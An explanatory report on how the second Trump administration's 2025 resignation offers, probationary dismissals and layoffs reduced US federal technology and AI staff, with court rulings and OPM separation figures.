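# Cuts to United States federal technical and AI capacity in 2025

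## Federal technical teams and job protections before 2025

The United States government employs software engineers, data scientists, security specialists and measurement scientists who build public websites, write technical standards, defend federal networks and, since 2024, test advanced AI models. In 2025 the second Trump administration cut these groups through dismissals, layoffs and paid offers to leave, and late that year it began to recruit technologists again. The cuts matter for AI policy because an agency that oversees AI needs people who can interpret test results and question vendors' claims, and many of those people had joined only a year or so earlier. Technical capacity here means the government's own staff, money and tools for building, testing and judging technology. Measuring how much was lost requires knowing how much the government had at the end of 2024.

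### The teams at the end of 2024

The Obama administration created the US Digital Service (USDS) inside the White House in 2014, after the failed launch of the health insurance site HealthCare.gov, to repair and improve agencies' online services. In 2024 it had about 220 staff serving terms of one to four years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) Executive Order* (2025). By then it had also helped the Department of Homeland Security set up three generative AI pilots and the Department of Veterans Affairs hire AI specialists, according to *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a White House progress report by the AI and Tech Talent Task Force.

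18F, also founded in 2014, was a consultancy of somewhat fewer than 100 people within the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs federal buildings, purchasing and shared technology. It helped agencies design, buy or build software, but only when they asked, whereas USDS sometimes joined troubled projects uninvited. Some of 18F's products, including the shared sign-in service Login.gov and the hosting platform Cloud.gov, became infrastructure that GSA offers across government. This account comes from *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025). Hartley co-founded 18F and is sympathetic to it, though the article is frank about the team's failures.

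The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, was far larger, with more than 3,000 federal employees. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023, had become a common reference for companies and agencies. The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a part of NIST, in November 2023. AISI's job was to test advanced models and write guidance on testing them, and it had at most a few dozen staff.

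The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defense agency in the Department of Homeland Security, employed more than 3,000 people. They helped federal agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems find and fix security holes. The consumer agencies had much smaller technical groups. The Federal Trade Commission opened an Office of Technology in 2023, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had technologists working with its lawyers and bank examiners. Each of these two groups had fewer than 100 people. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had engineers and data analysts who studied hazardous products.

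These teams had different degrees of legal protection. Congress founded NIST in 1901 and CISA in 2018, and only Congress can abolish them. Statutes also established the consumer agencies, but agency leaders chose to create their technologist teams. The executive branch created USDS, 18F and AISI on its own, so a president could remake USDS by executive order. Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, turning it into the US DOGE Service to carry out the work of his cost-cutting "Department of Government Efficiency".

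A founding statute protects an agency's existence much better than its staffing level. Under the general hiring law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025), each agency "may employ such a number of employees" as Congress funds from year to year. The clause allows an agency to hire up to that limit but sets no minimum.

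NIST, CISA and USDS relied mainly on annual appropriations, which USDS received through a White House technology account. The Biden administration asked Congress to let other agencies pay USDS up to $30 million for its services, but Congress did not agree. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve. 18F covered its salaries with a long-term loan from a GSA fund, which it had to repay from the fees it charged clients. Eaves and Hartley credit this arrangement with keeping the team useful, since agencies could decline to buy work they did not value, and with giving it time to turn one-off projects into shared products. They also note that 18F had to market its services continually, sometimes at the expense of more critical needs, and had no core funding to fall back on. Their analysis implies, though they do not say so, that closing a team funded by its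 clients saves public money only if the clients do not then buy the same work elsewhere.

### What order 14110 asked for

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It directed more than 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Many of these actions were technical, as the order's full text shows (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023).

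NIST had 270 days to extend its risk framework to generative AI, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and write guidelines for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. The Department of Energy was to build tools for judging whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Commerce Department was to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, the security of their model weights (the numbers that determine what a model does) and their red-team results. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

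CISA had to coordinate yearly assessments of how AI might make critical infrastructure easier to break or attack. Homeland Security also had to run a pilot project that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government software. Every agency covered by the order had to name a chief AI officer, and the White House budget office had to set minimum safeguards for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators, including the three consumer agencies, and Biden could encourage those regulators to act but did not require them to.

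Most of these tasks require technical knowledge. An official who cannot tell a hard test from an easy one will get little use from a developer's red-team report, and a computing threshold becomes outdated unless someone who follows the field revises it. The order therefore included a hiring drive, the AI talent surge, and directed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to consider faster routes into federal jobs. OPM opened two such routes. Direct-hire authority let agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for AI posts in six occupations. A separate authority allowed temporary appointments of up to four years for staff who would carry out the order.

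The AI and Tech Talent Task Force reported that agencies hired more than 150 people into "AI and AI-enabling" roles in the first five months, and that fellowship programs and USDS added 22. By the summer of 2024 the total had passed 200, against a goal of 500 by the end of September 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. The category was broader than machine-learning engineers and included lawyers, privacy specialists, program managers and recruiters. Agencies supplied their own numbers, and the totals excluded the Defense Department, which planned thousands of hires under the same label.

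The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checked 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements that were due by March 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that agencies had carried out all of them. This is good evidence of compliance but weaker evidence of skill, since an agency can appoint a chief AI officer on time and still have nobody able to test a model.

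Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed a replacement, which describes the earlier policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and calls for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim of American dominance in AI. The replacement does not mention staff. The revocation did not itself end anyone's job, but it removed the stated purpose of some appointments, especially the temporary ones, which OPM had authorized to implement Biden's order.

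### Appointments, probation and layoffs

How easily a federal employee can be dismissed depends more on the type of appointment and length of service than on the work. Most civilian staff, about 1.2 million in September 2024, are in the competitive service, which hires through open competition based on merit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment*, about a third of executive branch staff are in the excepted service, which covers jobs for which such competition is impractical. These jobs are grouped into lettered schedules. Schedule A includes attorneys and short-term jobs that meet a critical hiring need, and most USDS staff held Schedule A appointments.

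A new permanent employee in the competitive service starts as "career-conditional", serves one year of probation, and becomes a "career" employee after three years of continuous service. A term appointment lasts more than one year but less than four. Employees in the excepted service serve a trial period instead of probation, and those without veterans' preference generally need two years of service, rather than one, before they gain full protection against dismissal. A long-serving employee promoted to a first supervisory post goes on probation again.

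Before removing an employee with full job protections, an agency must give 30 days' written notice with reasons and allow time for an answer. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal, where the agency must prove the alleged conduct, show that it harmed the service, and defend the penalty as reasonable. Probationary employees have almost none of these protections, and before 2025 they could appeal only on narrow grounds such as partisan discrimination. Agencies still had to base their removal on performance or conduct, as GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) notes, so probation was not meant to be used for reducing staff numbers.

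The procedure for shrinking an office is the reduction in force (RIF), the formal federal layoff. An agency decides for itself whether it needs a RIF and which positions to abolish, but it may not use one to get rid of a particular person. The Congressional Research Service's *Reductions in Force (RIFs)* (2025) sets out the steps. The agency first draws a boundary around an organizational unit and a place. Within it, the agency groups jobs so similar that their holders could swap without much disruption. It then ranks the people in each group by four factors, in this order:

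1. Tenure: career staff past probation come first, then career-conditional and probationary staff, then people on term appointments.
2. Veterans' preference, within each tenure group.
3. Length of federal service.
4. Performance ratings, which add extra years of credit to length of service.

Layoffs start from the bottom of the list, normally with 60 days' notice. Employees who lose their posts may have a right to displace someone with lower standing elsewhere in the unit, and they can appeal if the agency broke the rules. OPM's training slides, *The Mechanics of RIF* (2025), describe parallel tenure groups for the excepted service, with permanent staff at the top and time-limited staff at the bottom. This ranking governed the 2025 layoffs. OPM did not propose putting performance ahead of tenure and length of service until March 2026 (*Reduction in Force*, 2026).

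In February 2025, two computer scientists at the same grade in the same office could have very different job protections. Suppose one joined through direct hire in April 2024 to evaluate AI models, and the other had maintained databases there for ten years. If the agency wanted to remove one of them, the database specialist would have a right to notice, a reply and a full appeal. The AI specialist, ten months into a year of probation, would have none of these. In a reduction in force, the AI specialist would be in the second tenure group and would leave first. Outstanding ratings or veterans' preference would not change that, because both count only within a tenure group. An AI specialist on a term appointment would rank lower still, and the agency could also let the term run out. These rules did not single out AI, but the government had recruited much of its AI expertise since late 2023,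 by the quickest routes available, so that expertise was concentrated among the people with the least protection.

On December 31, 2024, the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, had 48,804 employees, of whom GAO counts 8,010 (about 16 percent) as probationary. The figures were 34,111 of 231,337 (15 percent) at Homeland Security, which includes CISA, and 4,301 of 17,607 (24 percent) at the Department of Energy. These counts probably include some people who had already finished probation, because GAO used tenure codes that also cover conditional appointments. Conditional status lasts three years, while probation usually lasts one.

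The deferred resignation program, introduced in 2025, added a fourth way to leave, to which the job protections did not apply. Employees agreed to resign or retire by a set date and stayed on paid leave until then. The agency did not have to bring charges, rank employees or face an appeal, and it could make the offer to someone with ten years of service as easily as to a new employee. Federal personnel records list resignations, retirements, dismissals, layoffs and transfers as "separations", so a separation count alone does not show who chose to leave.

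### Shortages that predate the cuts

The federal technology workforce had few young workers before 2025. In March 2018, only 3 percent of the government's 84,097 technology specialists were under 30, according to *3 percent of government tech workers are under 30* (2018) by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for a stronger civil service. The federal information technology workforce grew by nearly 5 percent in fiscal 2023, but the group's *Partnership research unveils latest federal workforce trends in two mission support fields* still found it short of young staff. Young workers were also scarce across the government, where people in their twenties made up about 8 percent of all employees, according to the OPM data behind the Economic Policy Institute's *Distribution of federal workforce by age*. The technology figure is old and may have improved by 2024, but an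 age profile like that points to many retirements ahead under any administration.

Federal hiring took an average of 101.2 days in fiscal 2023, four days longer than two years before, and 94 days for information technology managers, according to government data reported in FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. Private employers took less than half that time, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Hiring Policy Primer* (2024). The primer also criticizes many agencies for screening applicants by asking them to rate their own skills. Candidates rated themselves as experts, and managers had to sort out the unqualified ones by hand.

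Applications to the government's technology talent programs for AI roles nearly quadrupled in the month after Biden's order, and USDS hired 23 of the 3,109 people who applied during the surge. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force saw pay as a bigger obstacle than lack of interest, because it thought the government could not match private-sector pay for technical roles. Agencies told the task force they needed over 350 specialists to meet current needs, on top of the 500 or more hires they planned. The task force also surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies. More than half thought their organization lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI, and about half had no access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit it. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and the task force was asking Congress for money.

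GAO, which had no budget request to support, came to a similar view of the wider workforce. Federal News Network's *‘How you do it matters’* (2025) reported that GAO kept skill gaps across the government on its 2025 list of high-risk problems, while noting some progress. OPM, the agency responsible for helping others close those gaps, had long struggled to recruit and keep people with skills in project management and data analytics.

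## Orders and court rulings on the staff cuts

Between January 20 and April 24, 2025, the Trump administration issued the memos, emails and executive orders behind many of that year's staff cuts. Officials paid some employees to resign, dismissed recent hires and told agencies to prepare large layoffs. These documents and the lawsuits over them are good evidence of who gave which instructions, in what order and on what claimed authority, but they contain very little about who left or what skills they had.

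### The resignation offer and the layoff order

On January 20, 2025, Charles Ezell, OPM's acting director, gave agencies four days to list all their probationary employees. His memo, *Guidance on Probationary Periods, Administrative Leave and Details* (Ezell, 2025), pointed out that agencies could dismiss these employees without an appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. It also suggested paid leave for staff in offices that agencies were closing or restructuring.

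Eight days later, more than 2 million employees received an email headed "Fork in the Road" that offered them deferred resignation (Bednar 2025, *Breaking Down OPM's 'Fork in the Road' Email to Federal Workers*). Anyone who replied "Resign" would keep full pay and benefits until September 30 and would not have to return to the office. The email warned everyone else that most agencies would probably shrink and that a substantial number of employees would lose their job protections (OPM 2025, *Original Email to Employees*). A week later, *Legality of Deferred Resignation Program* (Ezell and Kloster 2025) confirmed that people who accepted would generally not have to work and would be exempt from layoffs.

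The offer excluded military personnel, postal workers, and staff in immigration enforcement and national security. Agencies could exclude other positions, but OPM itself did not exclude workers with scarce skills. An engineer with a private-sector job waiting could leave with eight months' pay, so the terms probably appealed most to some of the people agencies would find hardest to replace.

On February 11 Trump signed *Executive Order 14210* (Federal Register, 2025), which told agency heads to prepare "large-scale reductions in force". Cuts were to start with offices whose functions no law required, particularly those whose staff normally stayed home during a government shutdown. No statute had created 18F or the AI Safety Institute, so both were at risk. Many research and standards staff also do work that can stop during a shutdown. Agency heads could exempt positions needed for national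 security, homeland security or public safety. The order did not apply to the White House's own offices, including the renamed USDS.

The order also required the White House budget office to write a plan under which agencies would hire at most one person for every four who left. It let a DOGE official at each agency block hiring for a career vacancy unless the agency head overruled the decision.

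Trump's stated purpose was to eliminate "waste, bloat, and insularity", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order promised to "significantly reduce the size of government". In its January email, OPM also promised taxpayers higher standards and called for employees who were "reliable, loyal, trustworthy". Neither the order nor the email estimates the savings or names a technical skill the government meant to keep.

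### The dismissal of probationary staff

In a February 12 email, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave agencies until "the end of the day tomorrow" to dismiss the probationary employees they did not want to keep. It then extended the deadline to February 17 and applied it to all probationary employees whom agencies had not identified as mission-critical. The emails appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the main ruling on the dismissals. OPM also supplied a template letter in which the agency stated that its decision was "based on your performance". Each notice had to cite poor performance or conduct, but OPM told agencies that this did not have to be documented in an earlier evaluation.

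Agencies had to explain why they wanted to keep an employee. The National Transportation Safety Board kept all 20 of its probationary staff after its chair told OPM that nearly all of them were working on recent crashes and a bridge collapse. The Justice Department obtained exemptions for its lawyers. Both agencies cited the importance of the work without mentioning any individual's performance.

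Agencies dismissed 25,406 probationary employees in less than a month, by the court's count, but the cuts were uneven. The Interior Department dismissed about 1,700 people and Homeland Security only 313 (Doubleday, 2026, *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling*). GAO counted more than 34,000 probationary employees at Homeland Security. The court's total is not broken down by occupation, so it does not show how many of those dismissed were engineers or scientists.

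The best check on the performance claim comes from the Internal Revenue Service, which dismissed about 7,300 probationary employees with letters citing performance. Its inspector general found that 99.5 percent of them either had ratings of at least "fully successful" or had no rating, according to Nextgov's *The Trump administration is considering notifying probationary employees they were fired* (2025). More than half had no rating, so the figure does not prove that they were good at their jobs, but only 43 had a rating below "fully successful".

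The Department of Energy's dismissals show how this kind of selection could go wrong. Officials told the Associated Press that on the night of February 13 the department dismissed up to 350 staff of its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. About 30 percent of those dismissed worked at the Pantex Plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles warheads. Some employees lost email access before they learned they had been dismissed.

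By late the next day the agency's acting head had rescinded all but 28 of the dismissals, and managers were trying to reach people whose work accounts they had just closed. The Energy Department gave a much lower count of dismissals, fewer than 50, and described the jobs as mainly administrative and clerical. Its count may leave out people it had already recalled.

Selecting staff by appointment date means that a warhead specialist in the first year of a post is selected but a clerk with ten years' service is not. OPM allowed exemptions for critical roles, but agencies had a day or two to sort thousands of names. The Energy Department could correct its mistake quickly because the danger of losing nuclear weapons staff was obvious. The loss of someone who evaluates AI models or writes measurement standards would take longer to notice.

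### Probation after April 2025

On April 24 Trump ended the practice of automatically making new employees permanent if they weren't dismissed during probation. Under *Executive Order 14284* (Federal Register, 2025), the job ends on the last day of probation unless the agency certifies, within the preceding 30 days, that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The employee has to make the case for staying. The requirement applies to probationary periods ending on or after July 23, 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *Implementation of EO 14284* (2025).

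The order lets agency heads consider the agency's needs and goals, as well as performance and conduct, in their "sole and exclusive discretion". A manager can therefore dismiss a capable data scientist because priorities have changed, which the old rules did not allow. Agencies also no longer have to tell dismissed probationary staff what was wrong with their work. The order lets OPM decide when these staff may appeal, and OPM has since proposed to hear the appeals itself, in place of the Merit Systems Protection Board.

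In its *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order, the White House objected to new hires becoming "tenured civil servants by default". The change had some independent support. The board had recommended in 2005 that agencies should have to act before a probationary employee became permanent, and GAO had found that agencies made too little use of probation to remove poor performers. The drawback is that a good employee can now lose their job because a manager overlooked the certification. If an agency misses the certification through an administrative error, it has 30 days to ask OPM to reinstate the person.

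### The lawsuits over probationary dismissals

The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) and other unions and nonprofit groups sued on February 19, 2025, in *AFGE v. OPM*. After Judge William Alsup issued a temporary order against OPM, Ezell added a disclaimer to the January memo that OPM "is not directing agencies to take any specific performance-based actions". In a cover message, OPM (2025) denied that it had ever done so.

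The main question in the case was whether OPM had decided on the dismissals or only advised agencies. An opinion of March 14 from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) quotes a Defense Department email stating that its components "must terminate" all probationary staff "in accordance with direction from OPM". The government's best evidence was an OPM adviser's message that agencies could exempt "whomever they want". Judge Alsup concluded from the context that this message referred only to categories OPM had already suggested, such as disabled veterans. The agencies' requests for exemptions support this reading, because agencies would not have needed to ask if they were free to decide for themselves.

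On September 12, 2025, Alsup ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully. Congress gave each agency the power to hire and dismiss its own staff. OPM can order another agency to dismiss someone only if it finds that person unsuitable for federal employment, and it had made no such findings. Alsup barred OPM from repeating the instruction and required the agencies covered by the ruling to send dismissed employees letters saying that their dismissals were not based on performance. An agency did not have to send a letter to an employee if it swore that it had assessed that person individually.

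Alsup's ruling did not reinstate anyone. He wrote that reinstatement would normally follow, but the Supreme Court had "made clear enough" that it would overturn such orders. By then many of the dismissed employees had found other jobs, and reorganizations had abolished some of the posts. Agencies could still dismiss the same people if the agencies made the decision themselves.

Earlier temporary orders had achieved more. In March, Alsup ordered six agencies to reinstate dismissed staff. In *Maryland v. USDA*, a suit by a group of states, Judge James Bredar also ruled against the government. Most of the dismissed employees returned under these orders, and most were still at work in August, according to Defense One (2025). But the Supreme Court had suspended Alsup's order. In the Maryland case, the Fourth Circuit appeals court doubted in April that Bredar had jurisdiction, and in September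 it ordered the case dismissed because the states lacked standing to sue. Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Housing and Urban Development had dismissed their probationary staff a second time. Because Commerce includes NIST and the AI Safety Institute, the reinstatements restored less federal AI expertise than the overall result suggests.

The government's main argument on appeal is that Congress sent disputes over federal jobs to specialized bodies, so the district court had no power to hear them. Alsup answered that those bodies were barely working. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears most cases about probationary employees only if the Office of Special Counsel, a separate investigative agency, brings them. Trump had removed the heads of both, which left the board with too few members to decide cases, and the Office of Special Counsel's new leadership had sided with the agencies.

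At a Ninth Circuit hearing, Judge VanDyke pointed out that the agencies had carried out the dismissals and questioned whether the unions had sued the right party, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court skeptical of unions’ effort to reverse Trump federal worker firings*. If other judges take that view, the unions could lose despite strong evidence of OPM's role. The government appealed the September ruling within a week. By late August 2026, it had asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling, arguing that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

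Former Interior and Homeland Security employees took their cases to the board instead. It ruled that it had no jurisdiction because their dismissals were not reductions in force. Doubleday reports that their lawyers asked the Federal Circuit appeals court in July 2026 to overturn that decision. They argue that agencies cut jobs on a large scale without following the layoff rules, and that this failure should not let the agencies avoid review.

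People who took the deferred resignation offer have an even weaker claim to reinstatement, since the letter they accepted calls the choice "fully voluntary". In a separate challenge to the program, a First Circuit judge questioned the consequences of undoing it more than a year after employees had accepted, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Wary Of Reinstating 'Fork In The Road' Suit*.

### The lawsuits over layoffs

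Unions, nonprofit groups and cities challenged Executive Order 14210 in *AFGE v. Trump*. In May 2025, Judge Susan Illston blocked agencies from carrying out their layoff plans under the order. The Supreme Court lifted that block in July because it thought the government would probably succeed in arguing that the order and its implementing memo were lawful. The Court took no position on whether any agency's plan was lawful.

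That left the plaintiffs to challenge the plans one by one, and they needed the documents behind each plan to do so. In August a government lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that the plaintiffs had no right to those documents and called the request a "fishing expedition", according to Law360's *American Federation Of Government Employees, AFL-CIO, et al. v. Trump, et al*. Without the documents, it is hard for anyone outside government to tell whether an agency considered technical skills before choosing which offices to close.

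*Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions* (Heckman, 2026) reports that agencies sent layoff notices to thousands of employees during the 43-day government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025. Illston blocked the layoffs at agencies where the suing unions represented staff. In November, Congress ended the shutdown with an appropriations law that voided layoffs made since October 1 and barred new ones until January 30, 2026. Illston then enforced the law and ordered agencies to reinstate anyone they had already removed. Many of the affected employees would still have been on the payroll when Congress acted because, unlike the probationary employees, they had a notice period.

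The two sides settled in September 2026. The administration dropped its policy of layoffs during shutdowns, and agencies agreed to remove such layoffs from their shutdown plans and to give 30 days' notice before restoring them, according to *Unions Win Withdrawal of Shutdown Mass Firing Orders* (2026), a statement by SEIU, one of the unions. The settlement pauses the lawsuit and does not permanently prohibit the layoffs.

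Other cases could also weaken protections for long-serving staff. The administration has dismissed some employees by invoking the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution, which it argues civil service law cannot limit. The full Federal Circuit agreed in June 2026 to hear a challenge to such dismissals, a step it reserves for its most important cases (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October, Judge Jesse Furman in New York rejected the administration's argument, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation’s constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). If higher courts accept the argument, long-serving specialists could become as easy to dismiss as new hires.

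## Personnel records: how many technical specialists left

The federal personnel database is the main evidence on who left the government and from which jobs. It recorded about 350,000 separations in 2025, about 19,500 of them in computing, data and telecommunications jobs. The database is reliable on how many people left and when, but it is much weaker evidence of what they knew.

### How OPM counts employees

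Each agency keeps its own personnel files and sends extracts to OPM, which combines them in its Enterprise Human Resources Integration system. OPM's *Data Sources* (2026) describes a monthly snapshot of everyone an agency employs on the last day of the month, including people on unpaid leave, and a separate file of personnel actions such as hires, promotions and separations. Headcounts come from the snapshot and departures from the actions file, so the change in headcount from one year to the next does not exactly equal hires minus departures.

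Every federal job has a four-digit occupational series code, which analysts use to identify technology workers. Every separation also has a code for its type. Agencies use 385 for a dismissal during probation and 356 for a reduction in force, and in 2025 they had to add a further code to mark deferred resignations, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026).

OPM moved these data to a new public website in January 2026. The old one, FedScope, often ran six months or more behind, according to OPM's *Getting Started*. OPM now publishes monthly and adds late files. OPM's *Data Downloads* (2026) lists a fourth version of the June 2026 hiring file, and some Defense Department offices had still not supplied complete data for September. Two analysts who download data for the same month a few weeks apart can therefore get different numbers.

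### Why the published totals differ

In December 2025, OPM put departures at about 317,000. By mid-January the figure was over 320,000, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Both counts came before OPM released its December data. With that data included, Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* reported a total of 352,285 for January 20 to December 31.

There are three other counts. The Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (DeSilver, 2026) counted 348,219 separations over the whole calendar year. GAO asked the 24 largest agencies for their own figures, and the 22 that answered in full reported 377,722. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* gives the highest total, 386,826.

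| Source | Period | Coverage | Separations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSilver | January to December 2025 | OPM database, without transfers to federal jobs outside it | 348,219 |
| Nextgov/FCW | January 20 to December 31, 2025 | OPM database | 352,285 |
| GAO | Late December 2024 to January 10, 2026 | 22 large agencies, with transfers and temporary staff | 377,722 |
| Partnership for Public Service | January 20, 2025 through January 2026 | OPM database | 386,826 |

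Most of the difference comes from the end date. Employees who retired under the deferred resignation program could stay on paid leave until December 31, so they were still in the year-end snapshot but not the next one. The federal headcount fell from 2,074,649 at the end of December to 2,035,344 at the end of January, a drop of about 39,000. GAO's period ends just late enough to include many of these people.

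The choice of agencies matters less. Another GAO report, published in June 2026 and focused on probationary employees, used OPM's data for 11 of the same agencies. Those data show about 268,000 separations in calendar 2025, while the agencies' own reports, which run to January 10, add up to about 295,000. The difference of roughly 26,000 is about as large as the whole gap between 352,285 and 377,722. GAO's total leaves out the Small Business Administration, the US Agency for International Development and dozens of small agencies, but it includes others, such as Treasury and NASA, that also had many departures around the new year.

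Transfers and deaths together make up only about 3 percent of GAO's total. A scientist who moves from NASA to the Energy Department counts as a separation from NASA, even though the government still employs them. GAO also appears to have counted the State Department's Foreign Service, which OPM's public data exclude. GAO's starting headcount for State is 31,648, compared with 14,485 in DeSilver's table.

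Temporary staff inflate the totals more. GAO put 39,848 people in a category that covers dismissals for poor performance, other removals and the end of temporary appointments. At the Agriculture Department, which employs many seasonal workers, this category made up half of all separations between early October 2025 and early January 2026. Many of those jobs would have ended in any year. Ordinary turnover is also large. DeSilver counted 192,562 separations in 2024, about 156,000 fewer than in 2025.

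The change in headcount is a better measure of capacity than the number of departures. DeSilver puts the net loss at nearly 238,000 people, or 10.3 percent, between December 2024 and December 2025. Headcount did not rebound in the following months. OPM's *Workforce Size & Composition* (2026) gives 2,017,021 employees for September 2026, although that figure is provisional because of the missing Defense files.

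### Losses in technology jobs

Nextgov/FCW added up the figures for five job series: information technology management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications. Between January 20 and the end of 2025, 19,519 people left these jobs, and the net loss was 17,228. Agencies therefore hired about 2,300 people, or 12 for every 100 who left.

By DeSilver's count, agencies across the government hired about 34 people for every 100 who left. The president's rule of one new employee for every four departures would have allowed 25. The government as a whole therefore exceeded the limit, but agencies replaced technologists at only about half the rate it allowed. Much of the hiring was at agencies with exemptions from the freeze. Homeland Security, for example, hired 25,728 people and lost 27,934.

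The share of technologists who left is harder to calculate, because the published analyses give no total for the five series at the end of 2024. The closest figure covers information technology management, by far the largest of them. Despite its name, this series includes most of the government's IT specialists, from help desk staff to security engineers. *5 facts about the federal workforce that may surprise you* (Grabenstein, 2025) puts it at around 101,000 people in September 2024. DeSilver found that it shrank by 13,986 during 2025, or about 14 percent, compared with 10.3 percent for the whole workforce. The September figure is a reasonable base because total federal employment barely changed in the last three months of 2024.

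The base for all five series together must be larger than 101,000, so the share who left was at most about 19 percent and the net loss was at most about 17 percent.

MeriTalk used the same OPM release to count 17,074 departures in IT management and telecommunications alone. Dividing that count by the number of IT management staff gives 17 percent, which overstates the rate because it leaves telecommunications staff out of the denominator. About 15 percent of all federal employees left in 2025, so technologists were only slightly more likely to leave than their colleagues. Their numbers fell faster mainly because agencies hired few replacements.

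Subtracting MeriTalk's figure from Nextgov/FCW's leaves about 2,400 departures in computer science, computer engineering and data science. Anyone counting the people who could build or test AI models would probably start with these three job series, but they also include many people who never worked on AI.

Layoffs accounted for only about 450 of the 19,519 departures. MeriTalk breaks down the 435 layoffs in IT and telecommunications by agency. The Department of Health and Human Services laid off the most, 150, after an April 2025 restructuring that centralized its IT staff. State laid off 82, GSA 46 and Education 45.

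Deferred resignation was about twenty times as large, accounting for 8,910 departures, or 52 percent of those in IT and telecommunications, compared with 34 percent of all separations in GAO's data. The Defense Department lost 3,357 of these workers through the program and the Treasury lost 1,462. Better pay elsewhere and the number of technologists close to retirement could both explain the difference, but the published counts do not break down technology departures by age, so they cannot show which mattered more. The other 7,700 or so workers who left these fields retired, resigned, were dismissed or left in some other way.

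### The dispute over "voluntary" departures

OPM says that most of the people who left in 2025 did so voluntarily. This is right in the narrow sense that, in GAO's data, 83 percent of those who left resigned or retired, and under 2 percent lost their jobs in a reduction in force.

Many former employees dispute that they left voluntarily. Some told Nextgov/FCW that they quit because of toxic workplaces or because managers threatened them with layoffs if they refused the offer. In the January 2025 email, OPM warned that it could not give employees "full assurance regarding the certainty of your position". Many respondents to an exit survey said they felt forced to resign (Newhouse, 2026, *‘Exit survey’ of former feds finds fears of civil service politicization*). Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh (2026) argue in *Trauma, Not Dignity* that many of the resignations were coerced.

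Personnel codes can't show how many people resigned under pressure. Agencies put only 2,235 people in the category for those who resigned or retired in place of a demotion, dismissal or similar action. An engineer who resigned because they expected their office to close would normally be counted in the much larger groups of ordinary or deferred resignations. Exit surveys cover motives directly, but people who are angry about how they left may be more likely to answer. It seems safe to say that pressure influenced a substantial number of resignations, but how many is unknown.

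The answer mainly affects who is responsible, because an agency loses the same expertise either way. It may also affect how much of that expertise the agency can regain. Many of the former employees in Newhouse's report said they would be willing to return to their agencies.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, told Nextgov/FCW that gaps in federal technology skills existed "long before this administration". He said it was not surprising that some layoffs had gone too far, since managers had to act on the information they had. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, conceded that the departures had caused "quite a bit of disruption" but said he had not seen widespread major system failures.

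People also disagree about whether agencies needed the employees they paid to leave. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an analysis that found agencies later filled the jobs of about 20,600 people who had taken deferred resignation. OPM disputed the findings and pointed out that about 85 percent of those who left had not been replaced. The two figures are compatible, because 20,600 is about 15 percent of the Partnership's count of 136,822 deferred resignations. The government paid those 20,600 people for months of leave and then had to recruit for their jobs. The count does not distinguish between unfilled jobs that agencies did not need and those that a hiring freeze kept empty.

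### Science agencies and GSA

Research agencies generally lost a larger share of their staff than the government as a whole. The year-end effect is especially strong at some of them, so the table gives both December and January headcounts where available. The December figures come from OPM's database, and the January figures come from the agencies' reports to GAO.

| Agency | December 31, 2024 | December 31, 2025 | January 10, 2026 | Change to latest date |
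|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 1,719 | about 1,200 | 1,161 | −32.5% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 21,445 | 17,070 | not published | −20.4% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 12,441 | 9,984 | not published | −19.7% |
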